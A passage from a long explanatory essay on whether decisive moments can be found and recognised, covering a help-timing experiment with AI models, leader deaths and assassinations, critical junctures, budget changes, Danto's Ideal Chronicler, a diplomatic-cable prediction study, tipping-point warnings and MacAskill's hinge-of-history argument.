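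The rule fails because the difficulty score measures how likely failure is, while the value of help depends on how much it reduces that likelihood. If help raises the chance of success from 10% to 12% in one situation and from 60% to 90% in another, the rule assigns help to the first. The score also doesn't account for what the weak model will do afterwards, which determines whether the improvement lasts.

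They triggered help at random in 1,000 training tasks and recorded which situations led to which others. They used this record to work out a policy that asks for help only if doing so raises the chance of success by more than the total penalty for the extra requests it will lead to, including later ones. The penalty per request is fixed, and setting it higher makes the policy ask less often. They trained a model to follow this policy and tested it on new tasks.

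| Way of choosing when to help | Requests per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30.0% |
| Difficulty score | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| At random | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| Learned policy | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

The learned policy achieved 87% of the gain from constant help with about an eighth of the requests, and it beat random help by six tasks. The difficulty score did worse than random help by two tasks. These results come from only 40 test tasks, so the two-task gap could easily be chance. On a simpler set of tasks, the difficulty score did better than random help in one comparison, with 57.5% of tasks completed instead of 50%, but it used about twice as many requests.

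Requesting help at random also achieved nearly half of the gain with about a seventh of the requests. The first request on a task therefore helped much more than the average later one, even when its timing was random. Some of the learned policy's success must come from the same diminishing returns, and only the rest from recognising when help mattered most.

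## What political history shows

Economists have tested how much it matters who leads a country by studying leaders who died in office of causes unrelated to how the country was doing, such as heart attacks or plane crashes. Nobody can rerun a country's history, but these deaths change the leader at a more or less random moment.

### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because a country's troubles might have caused them, and kept 57 deaths from illness or accident for which they could measure economic growth before and after. For each death, they compared average growth in income per person in the five years before with that in the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

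Growth changed dramatically after some of the deaths. Chinese incomes grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. In Mozambique, incomes shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. But growth often changes a lot from one five-year period to the next even when no leader dies, and after many of the 57 deaths it did not seem to change. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes around deaths were larger than usual.

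Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of yearly growth due to everything except the leader, and let $\theta$ be the extra growth under a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Averaging over $T$ years reduces the variance of the noise to $\sigma^2/T$, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/T$. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, a change of leader adds $2\theta^2$. The variance with a change of leader, divided by the variance without one, is then

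$$J = 1 + \frac{T\,\theta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The measured ratio was 1.312, so the variance of the changes around deaths was 31% higher than usual. With $T = 5$ and $\sigma$ equal to 6 percentage points, $\theta$ is about 1.5 points of growth a year. A country that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up about 16% richer.

The average change in growth was almost exactly zero, as expected if successors are as likely to be better as worse. Economic conditions did not predict when leaders would die, apart from an odd exchange-rate result that disappeared when Jones and Olken removed a few extreme devaluations. The effect also remained when they excluded the first year or two after each death, so it was probably not just temporary turmoil.

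The effect came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 points of growth a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties or without a legislature. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in wars, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect.

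A leader makes thousands of decisions, so replacing a leader means replacing a whole policy. A study of growth rates can't show whether three of the new leader's decisions or three thousand made the difference. Mao's collectivisation of farming probably did a great deal of harm, but it took a long series of orders from him and his officials. So the evidence that autocrats matter doesn't show that a few moments do. The choice of leader is an exception because it is a single decision, and annual growth under two leaders picked at random would differ by about 1.7 percentage points on average.

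### Assassination attempts

Chance is easier to see in an assassination attempt. On 8 November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off beside where he had been speaking. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compares attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Its data cover 298 attempts from 1875 to 2004, 59 of them successful, according to Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008).

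Jones and Olken compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate leaders. They found that an autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if the attempt succeeded than if it failed, and that these moves tended to last. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader are often in trouble already, so comparing them with peaceful countries would mix up the effects of the death with those of the trouble. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones avoids this problem, provided that luck decides which attempts succeed.

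The 13 points are the difference between a successful attempt and a failed one, but an assassin can only choose whether to make an attempt. About one attempt in five killed its target. If the rate is similar for autocrats, an attempt raises the chance of a move to democracy by about 2.6 points compared with an attempt that is certain to fail. But a failed attempt could give the ruler an excuse to arrest opponents. If this makes the chance of a move to democracy 2.6 points lower than no attempt would, making an attempt has no effect on average.

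Before its outcome is known, then, an assassination attempt mainly makes the future less certain. A bullet's path may change a country's institutions, but the decision to fire has a much smaller expected effect, and possibly none in the direction the assassin wants.

### Telling leadership from luck

Without a natural experiment, it is easy to credit leaders with things they did not cause. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, showed this with the mayors of large American cities. They shuffled the order of each city's mayors, so that most terms no longer matched the years when those mayors were in office. The shuffled mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth. Even after lasting differences between cities were removed, they appeared to explain 34%, because neighbouring years tend to be alike whoever is mayor. The real mayors did no better than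 the shuffled ones.

Berry and Fowler used this shuffling as a general test. For national leaders and economic growth between 1876 and 2010, leaders' actual terms in office fitted the data better than 997 of 1,000 shuffled versions. The evidence was strong for countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy, weaker for those that had always been autocracies, and absent for those that had always been democracies. They estimated, again, that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Despite their doubts about earlier methods, their results largely confirmed what Jones and Olken had found. American governors affected public finances and property crime, but had no detectable effect on incomes or jobs.

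They also estimated that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. That figure is a ratio of standard deviations, with a leader effect of 1.5 points against 6 points for yearly growth. The leader effect is only about 6% of the variance, which is the usual measure of how much a cause explains. By that measure, nearly all of the variation from year to year comes from something other than who is in charge.

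Leaders in democracies could still be powerful despite the lack of an effect there. If parties and voters tend to pick people of similar ability, replacing one leader with another changes little, although replacing either with a random citizen might change a lot. An election between two such candidates is not pivotal for growth, even if the office is powerful.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, asked which individual leaders deserve credit for growth. They first removed whatever was happening in the region as a whole that year. They then treated what was left as the sum of a leader's effect, a lasting country effect and yearly noise, with standard deviations of 1.33, 0.65 and about 4.6 points. Suppose a country outgrows its region by 3 points a year during a leader's six years in office. If we ignore growth under the country's other leaders, which Easterly and Pennings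 also used, the share to credit to this leader is

$$\frac{1.33^2}{1.33^2 + 0.65^2 + 4.58^2/6} \approx 0.31$$

The best estimate of the leader's contribution is therefore 0.9 points a year, with a 95% range of about −1.2 to 3.1. The range would exclude zero only if the country outgrew its region by about 7 points a year for all six years.

Few leaders come close to that. Of 646 who served at least three years, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the growth effects of only 44 from zero, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first. Deng Xiaoping, widely credited with China's boom, was not among the 44, while the American presidents Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were among those with negative effects. In simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their terms produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally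 good. In the version published five years later, Easterly and Pennings (2025) calculated uncertainty differently, and again only a few leaders stood out.

These results are consistent with leaders having substantial effects. In the simulations, about 40% of leaders would stand out if yearly noise had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5. The noise also helps explain why autocrats did not dominate the list. Growth was almost twice as noisy in their countries as in democracies, while their quality varied somewhat more than that of democratic leaders, and this difference in quality could be due to chance.

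A more serious problem is that these methods can miss decisions whose effects outlast the leader, which are the kind that would matter most. Easterly and Pennings compare each leader with others from the same country, so a leader whose reforms also raise growth under every successor gets little credit for them. They acknowledge that their approach would give too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have changed China permanently. Comparing leaders only with their predecessors left most of the results unchanged, but it still ignores growth after a leader has left. Berry and Fowler likewise assume that leaders affect outcomes only while in office.

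Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether autocrats help or harm economic growth, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats with unusually good growth were only as common as chance would predict, but those with unusually bad growth were significantly more common. Growth fell under the unsuccessful autocrats. Under the apparently successful ones, it was no better than before they took power, so they seem to have benefited from a boom already under way.

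If researchers select autocrats for bad growth, they will tend to find that growth fell when those autocrats took power, even if the autocrats were merely unlucky. Selecting autocrats for good growth should likewise produce a rise, but Rizio and Skali found none. Their results suggest that one person with few constraints can damage an economy much more easily than improve it.

### Critical junctures

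If institutions determine how much a leader can do, the decisions that create institutions may matter more than the choice of any one leader. Many political scientists think that such decisions cluster in *critical junctures*, when choices are unusually open and their results unusually lasting. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen define these as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. "Short" is relative to how long the results last, so a juncture can take several years if its results last for generations.

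On this view, existing laws and interests usually leave people little room to change an institution. A war, depression or revolution temporarily loosens these constraints, and the choices a few people make during that period become hard to reverse, often because of increasing returns.

Capoccia and Kelemen suggest two measures of how critical a juncture is. The *probability jump* is how much the choices made during the juncture change the chance of the outcome. *Temporal leverage* is how long the results last compared with the juncture itself. Suppose a two-year constitutional convention raises the chance that a country becomes a federation from 30% to 90%, and the federation lasts a century. The probability jump is then 60 points and the temporal leverage is 50. But the 60 points could come from one vote or from hundreds of small bargains, so even a very critical juncture need not contain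 a pivotal decision.

A historian who starts from lasting institutions and looks back for their origins will nearly always find a founding moment, and will overlook moments when change was equally possible but did not happen. Partly for this reason, Capoccia and Kelemen insist that a critical juncture need not lead to change. If a country seriously considered a new constitution and narrowly rejected it, that was still a critical juncture. To identify one, the historian has to show that people at the time could plausibly have chosen differently.

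Path dependence can also occur without a critical juncture. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, for example, no short period has a disproportionate effect on the outcome.

### Gradual change

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen objected, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), to a picture of history in which institutions change only in short upheavals and otherwise just reproduce themselves. They argued that small steps can transform an institution without any break. Their book and *Explaining Institutional Change* (James Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describe several ways this happens, including three that leave the old rules in place:

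- *Layering* adds new rules to the existing ones. A government might leave the public pension alone but introduce subsidised private accounts, which then grow until most retirement income comes from them.
- In *drift*, the rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect. The American federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and still $7.25 in July 2024, when it bought almost a third less.
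- *Conversion* puts existing rules to a new use. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 against business monopolies, but courts soon used it against trade unions as well.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type of change depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block new ones, and on how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

| | Little freedom | Much freedom |
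|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block changes | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block changes | Displacement (new rules replace the old) | Conversion |

Drift involves decisions, because doing nothing is also an option. Nobody voted to cut the minimum wage, but Congress could have raised it in any of those fifteen years. Each year without an increase reduced the wage's value by about 2.5%. A clause tying the wage to prices would have prevented the entire loss, so in this case a single decision to adopt a conditional rule could have replaced fifteen separate decisions to raise the wage.

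### Two accounts of American Social Security

The American public pension fits both theories. On the critical juncture account, the Great Depression wiped out many people's savings, discredited the old arrangements and gave President Franklin Roosevelt large majorities in Congress, which passed the Social Security Act in August 1935. Workers earned a right to a pension by paying a special tax on their wages. Roosevelt said that because of those taxes "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". With each year of contributions, more people stood to lose if the program were abolished.

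On the gradual account, the 1935 Social Security scheme was a modest beginning. It left out farm and domestic workers and covered only about half of the workforce. Congress added benefits for wives and survivors in 1939. In 1940, the first year of monthly pensions, the scheme paid $35 million to about 222,000 people. At the end of the 1940s, more old people were still receiving means-tested welfare than Social Security pensions. In 1950, Congress raised pensions by an average of 77% and extended the scheme to about ten million more workers. It added disability insurance in 1956 and automatic increases in line with prices in 1972. By 2023, the scheme was paying benefits to about 67 million people.

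The two accounts agree on the events but imply different things about what would have happened otherwise. If Congress had rejected the bill in 1935, the United States would probably still have introduced a public pension eventually. Germany had done so in 1889 and Britain in 1908, and nearly every rich country has one now. The decisions of 1935 therefore probably mattered less for whether Americans got a public pension than for its design, which used a tax on wages and a record of each worker's contributions.

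The 1950 vote may have affected the size of the scheme at least as much as the 1935 Act did. The Act contained no rule for extending coverage or raising pensions, so later Congresses had to decide on every extension themselves, whereas the smallpox teams were carrying out a strategy already in force. The 1972 law added a rule for raising pensions, which has protected them from the drift that eroded the minimum wage.

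### Large and small budget changes

Case studies like this cannot show how often institutions change in bursts, but government budgets provide thousands of changes to compare. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described long periods of near-stability in American policy that ended in sudden shifts. They called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term borrowed from the study of fossils.

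The older theory of budgets was *incrementalism*, in which officials start from last year's figure and adjust it slightly. If each adjustment is the sum of many small, independent influences, the changes should roughly follow a normal curve. Jones, Baumgartner and James True tested this on American budgets from 1947 to 1995 in *Policy Punctuations* (1998), and *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) extended the work to other countries. The percentage changes included far more tiny changes than a normal curve would, more very large ones, and fewer moderate ones.

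The usual measure of this shape is *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal curve. High kurtosis indicates that extreme changes are more common than under a normal curve, but it doesn't measure their share of all change. That share can be modest even when the kurtosis is infinite. The table lists this share for four standard distributions, counting both increases and cuts as positive amounts. The two *t*-distributions have tails like a Pareto distribution's.

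| Distribution of changes | Kurtosis | Share of total change from the largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 15% |
| Double exponential | 6 | 20% |
| *t*, with tail exponent 3 | Infinite | 23% |
| *t*, with tail exponent 2 | Undefined | 31% |

The budget data are strong evidence against simple incrementalism, but small and moderate changes could still make up most of the total change. The programmes that grew the most may be exceptions because, by the catastrophe principle, an unusually large total tends to come from one very large change.

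High kurtosis can also result from pooling calm and volatile programmes. Suppose nine programmes have normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 2%, and a tenth has normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 20%. The pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25, even though no single programme shows bursts.

Percentages can mislead in other ways too. If a $10 million programme doubles, the change is 100% but only $10 million. A 2% increase in a $100 billion programme is 200 times as much money. Emergency spending that lasts one year appears as two large changes, a rise and a fall that cancel out. A programme that grows by 3% every year doubles in 24 years without a large change in any single year.

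### Large changes without a large decision

Jones and Baumgartner explain the bursts by limited attention and *friction*, the obstacles a proposal must overcome to become law. Legislators can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they tend to ignore a problem until it is serious. Baumgartner and colleagues found some support for this explanation in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (2009), which compared different stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, kurtosis was higher for institutions where decisions were harder to make.

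Friction can produce a large change without a pivotal decision. Suppose the need for a programme grows each year by 1% of its original budget, and the legislature acts only when the gap reaches 10%. The budget then stays flat for nine years and rises by 10% in the tenth. The tenth year's vote accounts for all of the recorded change, but if it had failed, the gap would have reached 11% a year later and the pressure to act would have been greater. The vote probably made only about a year's difference. The rule that kept the legislature from acting earlier had a much larger effect, since it left the programme underfunded for nine years.

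Some large changes happen without a vote. In a recession, spending on unemployment benefits rises because more people qualify under rules that legislators passed years earlier.

A sudden change that clearly began with a decision may also depend on later decisions and events. American defence spending rose from about $14 billion in the 1950 fiscal year to about $53 billion in 1953, mainly because of the Korean War. President Harry Truman's decision to send troops in the summer of 1950 may well have been pivotal. But Congress approved the money in a series of votes, and the cost depended heavily on China's entry into the war that autumn, which General Douglas MacArthur had told Truman was very unlikely.

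## Whether decisive moments can be recognised in advance

When Truman sent troops to Korea, he did not know that China would enter the war, so he could not know how destructive it would become. The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that even a perfectly informed observer would often be unable to tell how important an event was as it happened. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who learns of and records everything the moment it happens, including what people are thinking. In May 1618 the Chronicler could have recorded how Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors out of a window in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the war's length depended on later events.

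Danto called statements like "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" *narrative sentences*. They describe one event by referring to a later one, so nobody can know they are true until the later event has happened. Prediction is still possible. Van den Akker (2025) notes in *Knowledge and Narrative* that a reader in 1965 might have had good evidence that Danto's own book would become a classic, but only later readers could know that it had.

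Danto also tried to show that nobody can know future history. One of his arguments was that people can often falsify predictions about what they will do. If a historian announces that a government will sign a treaty in May, the government can sign it in April. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, replied that the argument works only for events that somebody could easily change, so it limits knowledge of the future without ruling it out.

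*What did Danto show?*, a 2026 preprint, adds that people may miss an event's significance because they lack the concept for it, as they did before the concept of sexual harassment existed. But it considers the practical importance of Danto's argument negligible, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler* (Virmajoki, 2025) objects that Danto confuses an event's properties with its relations to other events. If so, the Chronicler's record of 1618 may be a complete account of 1618 itself.

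Whether a decision is pivotal depends on the probabilities at the time, so someone deciding where to act doesn't need to know what later historians will know. Kennedy's advisers could see, without knowing how the crisis would end, that an air strike might lead to nuclear war. Danto's argument therefore leaves open how often people can recognise a pivotal decision when they face one.

### Two million diplomatic cables

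*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people can recognise historic events as they happen. The study used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of them, about one in 1,130, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy.

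The researchers gave each cable two scores. The first was based on how its author had marked it, for example as secret, urgent, routine or "Cherokee", which meant that the president or secretary of state should see it. Two historians familiar with the period chose 22 such details and gave each a positive or negative weight. This first score was the sum of the cable's weights.

The second score came from a classifier, a program that learned which features of the 1973–1978 cables, in their text as well as their markings, went with later selection. The researchers then tested both scores on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had selected 168. For each score, the researchers chose the cut-off that best balanced false alarms against misses.

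| | Authors' markings | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cables above the cut-off | 770 | 200 |
| Of these, later selected | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Selected cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of selected cables found | 10% | 16% |

The low precision is mostly due to the low *base rate*, the proportion of all cables that the historians selected. The odds that an alarm is right are

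$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of selected cables that trigger an alarm}}{\text{share of other cables that trigger an alarm}}$$

The markings that authors gave their cables triggered an alarm for 10.1% of the selected cables and 0.23% of the others. The odds that a cable was selected were 1 to 1,914 before an alarm, and an alarm multiplied them by about 43, to about 1 to 44. If half of all cables had been important, about 98% of alarms would have been correct with the same markings and cut-off.

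Risi and colleagues showed this by mixing the selected cables with different numbers of unselected ones. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of selected cables found and equals 1 if there are no errors. The best score using the cable authors' markings fell from 0.86 with equal numbers of selected and unselected cables to 0.24 with a hundred unselected cables for each selected one, and to 0.05 with the full set. They concluded that Danto was substantively correct, and that the task would be even harder in the real world, which contains far more trivial events than any archive.

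The classifier can be more useful with a lower cut-off. According to Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), it could discard 96% of the cables and still keep 80% of those the historians selected. For 1979, that would leave about 12,900 cables, including about 134 of the 168 the historians selected. Only about 1% of the remaining cables would be ones they selected, but an archivist could read 12,900 cables much more easily than 321,654.

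### What the cable study leaves open

A diplomat who marks a cable secret and urgent is deciding who should read it and how soon, not predicting what historians will think. The two highest-scoring false alarms reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders, and such reports may well need secrecy even if nothing comes of them. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that people can't recognise important moments.

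The diplomats also recognised several of the period's major events. Of the ten cables that scored highest based on their markings, eight were about events such as the Iranian Revolution, the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia and the second treaty on limiting strategic nuclear weapons. A major event produces many cables, and the historians had no reason to print them all. The researchers read the classifier's 173 false alarms and found that 83 were about the same subjects as its correct choices. Counting those as correct would raise its precision from 13.5% to 55%. Many of the misses may also overstate the classifier's errors, since it can miss one cable about an event and flag another.

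Selection by historians is also a poor measure of causal importance. Emily Erikson, a sociologist quoted by Scientific American, noted that it depended on the subjective judgement of a few people. Historians may choose a cable because it describes a revolution clearly, even if the cable had no influence on events. A decision that prevents a war may leave little to document. The selected cable with the second-lowest classifier score came from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It may have become historic because later readers cared more about gay rights, whatever effect the review had.

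The test was too generous in one respect, because the classifier learned from selections that historians made decades later, so nobody in 1979 could have trained it. On the other hand, it represented each cable as a mixture of 500 topics, which captures little of a cable's content, and a knowledgeable reader might have done better.

The study's main limitation is that it covers cables rather than decisions. Most cables don't set out alternatives, and the data don't show what would have happened under a different choice. The study is good evidence that official markings poorly predict which documents historians will print, but weak evidence about whether people can recognise pivotal decisions.

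### What better data would look like

In the ideal data set Risi and colleagues described, experts would list all events as they happened, including trivial ones, and rate their importance. Decades later, another team would rate the same events by the same rules. Such a data set would remove the problems with markings and duplicate cables, but researchers would still be comparing two sets of opinions about importance.

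To test whether people can recognise pivotal decisions, researchers would need forecasts for each option before anyone chose. Suppose forecasters predict, for each of 100 upcoming votes in legislatures, that passing the measure will raise the chance of a stated result by 30 percentage points. Only one option happens in each case, so researchers can't check any single forecast. But if the votes are so close that chance largely settles them, and half of the measures pass, the result should be about 30 points more common where they passed if the forecasts are right. If the difference is only 5 points, the forecasters greatly overestimated how pivotal the votes were.

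Past decisions could supply evidence sooner. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which historians predict what unseen documents will show and the organisers check their answers. Many British government files stay closed for twenty years, so historians could publish predictions before the files open, for instance about how close a cabinet came to choosing differently. Such a tournament would test whether historians can tell which decisions could have gone another way, but not whether they can judge what the other choice would have led to.

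### Scheduled and unannounced moments

Some important decisions have a known date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and required its members to meet 25 years later to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or only for fixed periods. Diplomats could therefore draft texts and seek support well before the conference, where members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995. A one-off intervention is practical in such a case because people know when to make it.

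However, a decision with a fixed date may not matter much. The treaty's members also hold a review conference every five years, and several of these have ended without an agreed final document. New York State asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise its constitution, and they said no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. Everyone knew the date of the 2000 American presidential election years ahead, but nobody could have known then that 537 votes in Florida would decide it.

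When an election or conference is scheduled in advance, opponents can prepare for it too. If both sides have already spent heavily on an election, a little more money may change very little. The best opportunity may come earlier, when people are choosing candidates or setting a conference's agenda and fewer people are paying attention.

Other decisive moments come without warning. On 9 November 1989 the East German official Günter Schabowski mistakenly told a press conference that new rules allowing travel to the West applied immediately. Crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, and border officers without clear orders had to decide within hours whether to let them through. As with the submarine B-59, only earlier training or standing orders could have helped, and these would have had to cover a large peaceful crowd without anyone knowing when one would come.

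Such preparation is a conditional intervention, and much of its cost comes from waiting. Suppose a certain kind of crisis has a 10% chance of happening each year. A team that stands ready for it will wait ten years on average, and has a 35% chance of seeing no crisis in its first decade. A team preparing for a conference on a known date might need only one year. If both teams cost the same per year, the standing team has to do about ten times as much good when the crisis comes to be as cost-effective. A team that can respond to several kinds of crisis will wait less.

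### Warnings before a tipping point

A team could save most of that cost if unannounced changes gave some warning. Many researchers have looked for warnings of *tipping points*, at which a slowly changing system suddenly moves to a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky. Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out the main idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called *critical slowing down*.

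In a simple model, a fraction $r$ of the system's deviation from its normal state remains at each step, and a new random shock with a variance of 1 is added. An observer should then see a deviation with a variance of $1/(1-r^2)$ and a correlation of $r$ between one step and the next.

| Fraction remaining, $r$ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance | Correlation between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
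| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 0.99 |

At $r = 1$, the system no longer returns to normal. An observer can therefore look for rising variance and correlation without knowing what is changing the system.

*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, 2012) criticised much of the evidence for these signals, because researchers had often looked for them in systems already known to have tipped. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lakes tip, and that the signal appears in 9 of those 10 and in 198 (20%) of the other 990. A study of only the lakes that tipped would find the signal in 90% of them, but across all 1,000 lakes only 9 of 207 warnings, or about 4%, would be right. Studying only systems that tipped can also produce a signal where there is no slowing down. If a lake tips through a chance run of bad shocks, its last few readings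 will tend to drift in one direction, which raises the measured variance and correlation.

Recent papers describe more ways these signals can fail. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that gradually lose stability from stable ones that a single large shock pushes into another state. Critical slowing down is a sign of the first process, so it would not have warned of a sudden shock such as an assassination. In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), systems with several interacting quantities sometimes showed the usual signals only very close to the tipping point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) warns that similar signals can appear when no tipping point is near. Measuring correlations over longer periods, a partial remedy described in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), helps avoid false alarms from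 slow drift.

Even a reliable signal would show only that a system was becoming fragile, not which action would help. The difficulty score in the household-task experiments failed for much the same reason.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by including honeybee colonies that survived. They analysed ten hives in northern Italy, five of which collapsed after parasitic mites infested them. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers measured how often a warning trend would be stronger in a randomly chosen hive that collapsed than in one that survived; a result of 50% would be no better than guessing.

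| Warning trend | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising correlation between readings | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

Falling temperature gave the best warning, although it is not a sign of critical slowing down. But at the cut-off that best separated hives that collapsed from hives that survived, the daily averages gave a warning for only three of the five that collapsed and for all five that survived. The 20-minute readings gave a warning for all ten. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but simulations also suggested that the standard signals would come too late. No lasting signal was statistically significant with one year of data, however frequent the readings, and even with an ideal 27-year record, significant signals took about 1,600 days to appear.

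Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect warning could still help a beekeeper if it came a month ahead and allowed preventive action. In this experiment, though, the five hives that survived were the ones that had been treated, so a beekeeper could have predicted which hives would survive without using the temperature.

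## The long-term future: decisive periods, lock-in and gradual change

Philosophers have asked whether a whole century can be decisive. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit gave almost no argument for this claim, so William MacAskill tried to make it precise and test it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

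MacAskill describes two views that could make the present an unusually influential time. On the *time of perils* view, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, people now have the power to destroy themselves, and the danger will fall once they learn to control that power or settle other planets. On the *value lock-in* view, a coming technology, most likely artificial intelligence, will let whoever controls it keep their values in force for the rest of history.

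### The most influential time

MacAskill measures a time's influence by the expected good an extra unit of resources would do if someone spent it directly then instead of investing it for later.

This definition takes account of what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have redirected all of human history but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept quiet. The definition is close to the third reading of the original question, which is about where extra effort would do most given what anyone can know.

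He tests the claim that you and I are among the most influential people who will ever live (the top million, say), in a civilisation that survives and spreads to the stars. His first objection concerns the *prior*, the probability we should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. He relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, under which people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone who ever lives. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being in the top million is one in 100 million. If a trillion trillion are to come, it is one in a million trillion.

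Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a number called the *Bayes factor*. Raising a claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires a factor of about 11 million. By MacAskill's figures, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal and concern technologies that mostly don't exist yet, and he could not see why they should be much stronger evidence than such a trial.

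He also thought that anyone who reaches such a conclusion should suspect their own reasoning, much as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People easily overrate their own times. More than 2,200 years ago the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the other states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The king did unify China, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later. (Li Si was not entirely wrong, since later dynasties kept returning to the idea of a unified empire.)

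MacAskill's second objection is that influence has grown over time and will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. They knew nothing about most of the dangers to humanity and would have done more good by passing their money on to us. Our descendants may find our science and morals similarly mistaken.

MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, so one disaster or one movement can reach all of humanity. The economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew at only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce $10^{19}$ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If new technologies decide the long-term future, the decisive ones will probably arrive while growth is fast. But that could be at any point in the next few centuries, and he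 concluded that the most influential people have probably not been born yet.

### Testing the prior

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the prior in MacAskill's 2019 draft. Human extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so Ord thought that early centuries should get more of the probability.

Ord suggested using *Laplace's rule of succession*. If an event has not happened in $n$ periods, and we know nothing else about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in the next period is $1/(n+2)$. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for this century. But Ord estimated that about one in twenty of the people who have ever lived are alive now. If we count lives instead of years, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. Ord preferred a variant that gives roughly half these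 figures.

The table shows what happens to three priors when the same evidence comes in.

| Prior | Before the evidence | After a Bayes factor of 3 | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% |

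Evidence strong enough to count as decisive leaves the probability in the first row negligible but makes the one in the last row high, so the answer depends largely on the choice of prior. However, the first row is about being one of the most influential people, while the other two are about a one-off event happening in a given period. A lock-in could happen this century without anyone now alive being able to affect it.

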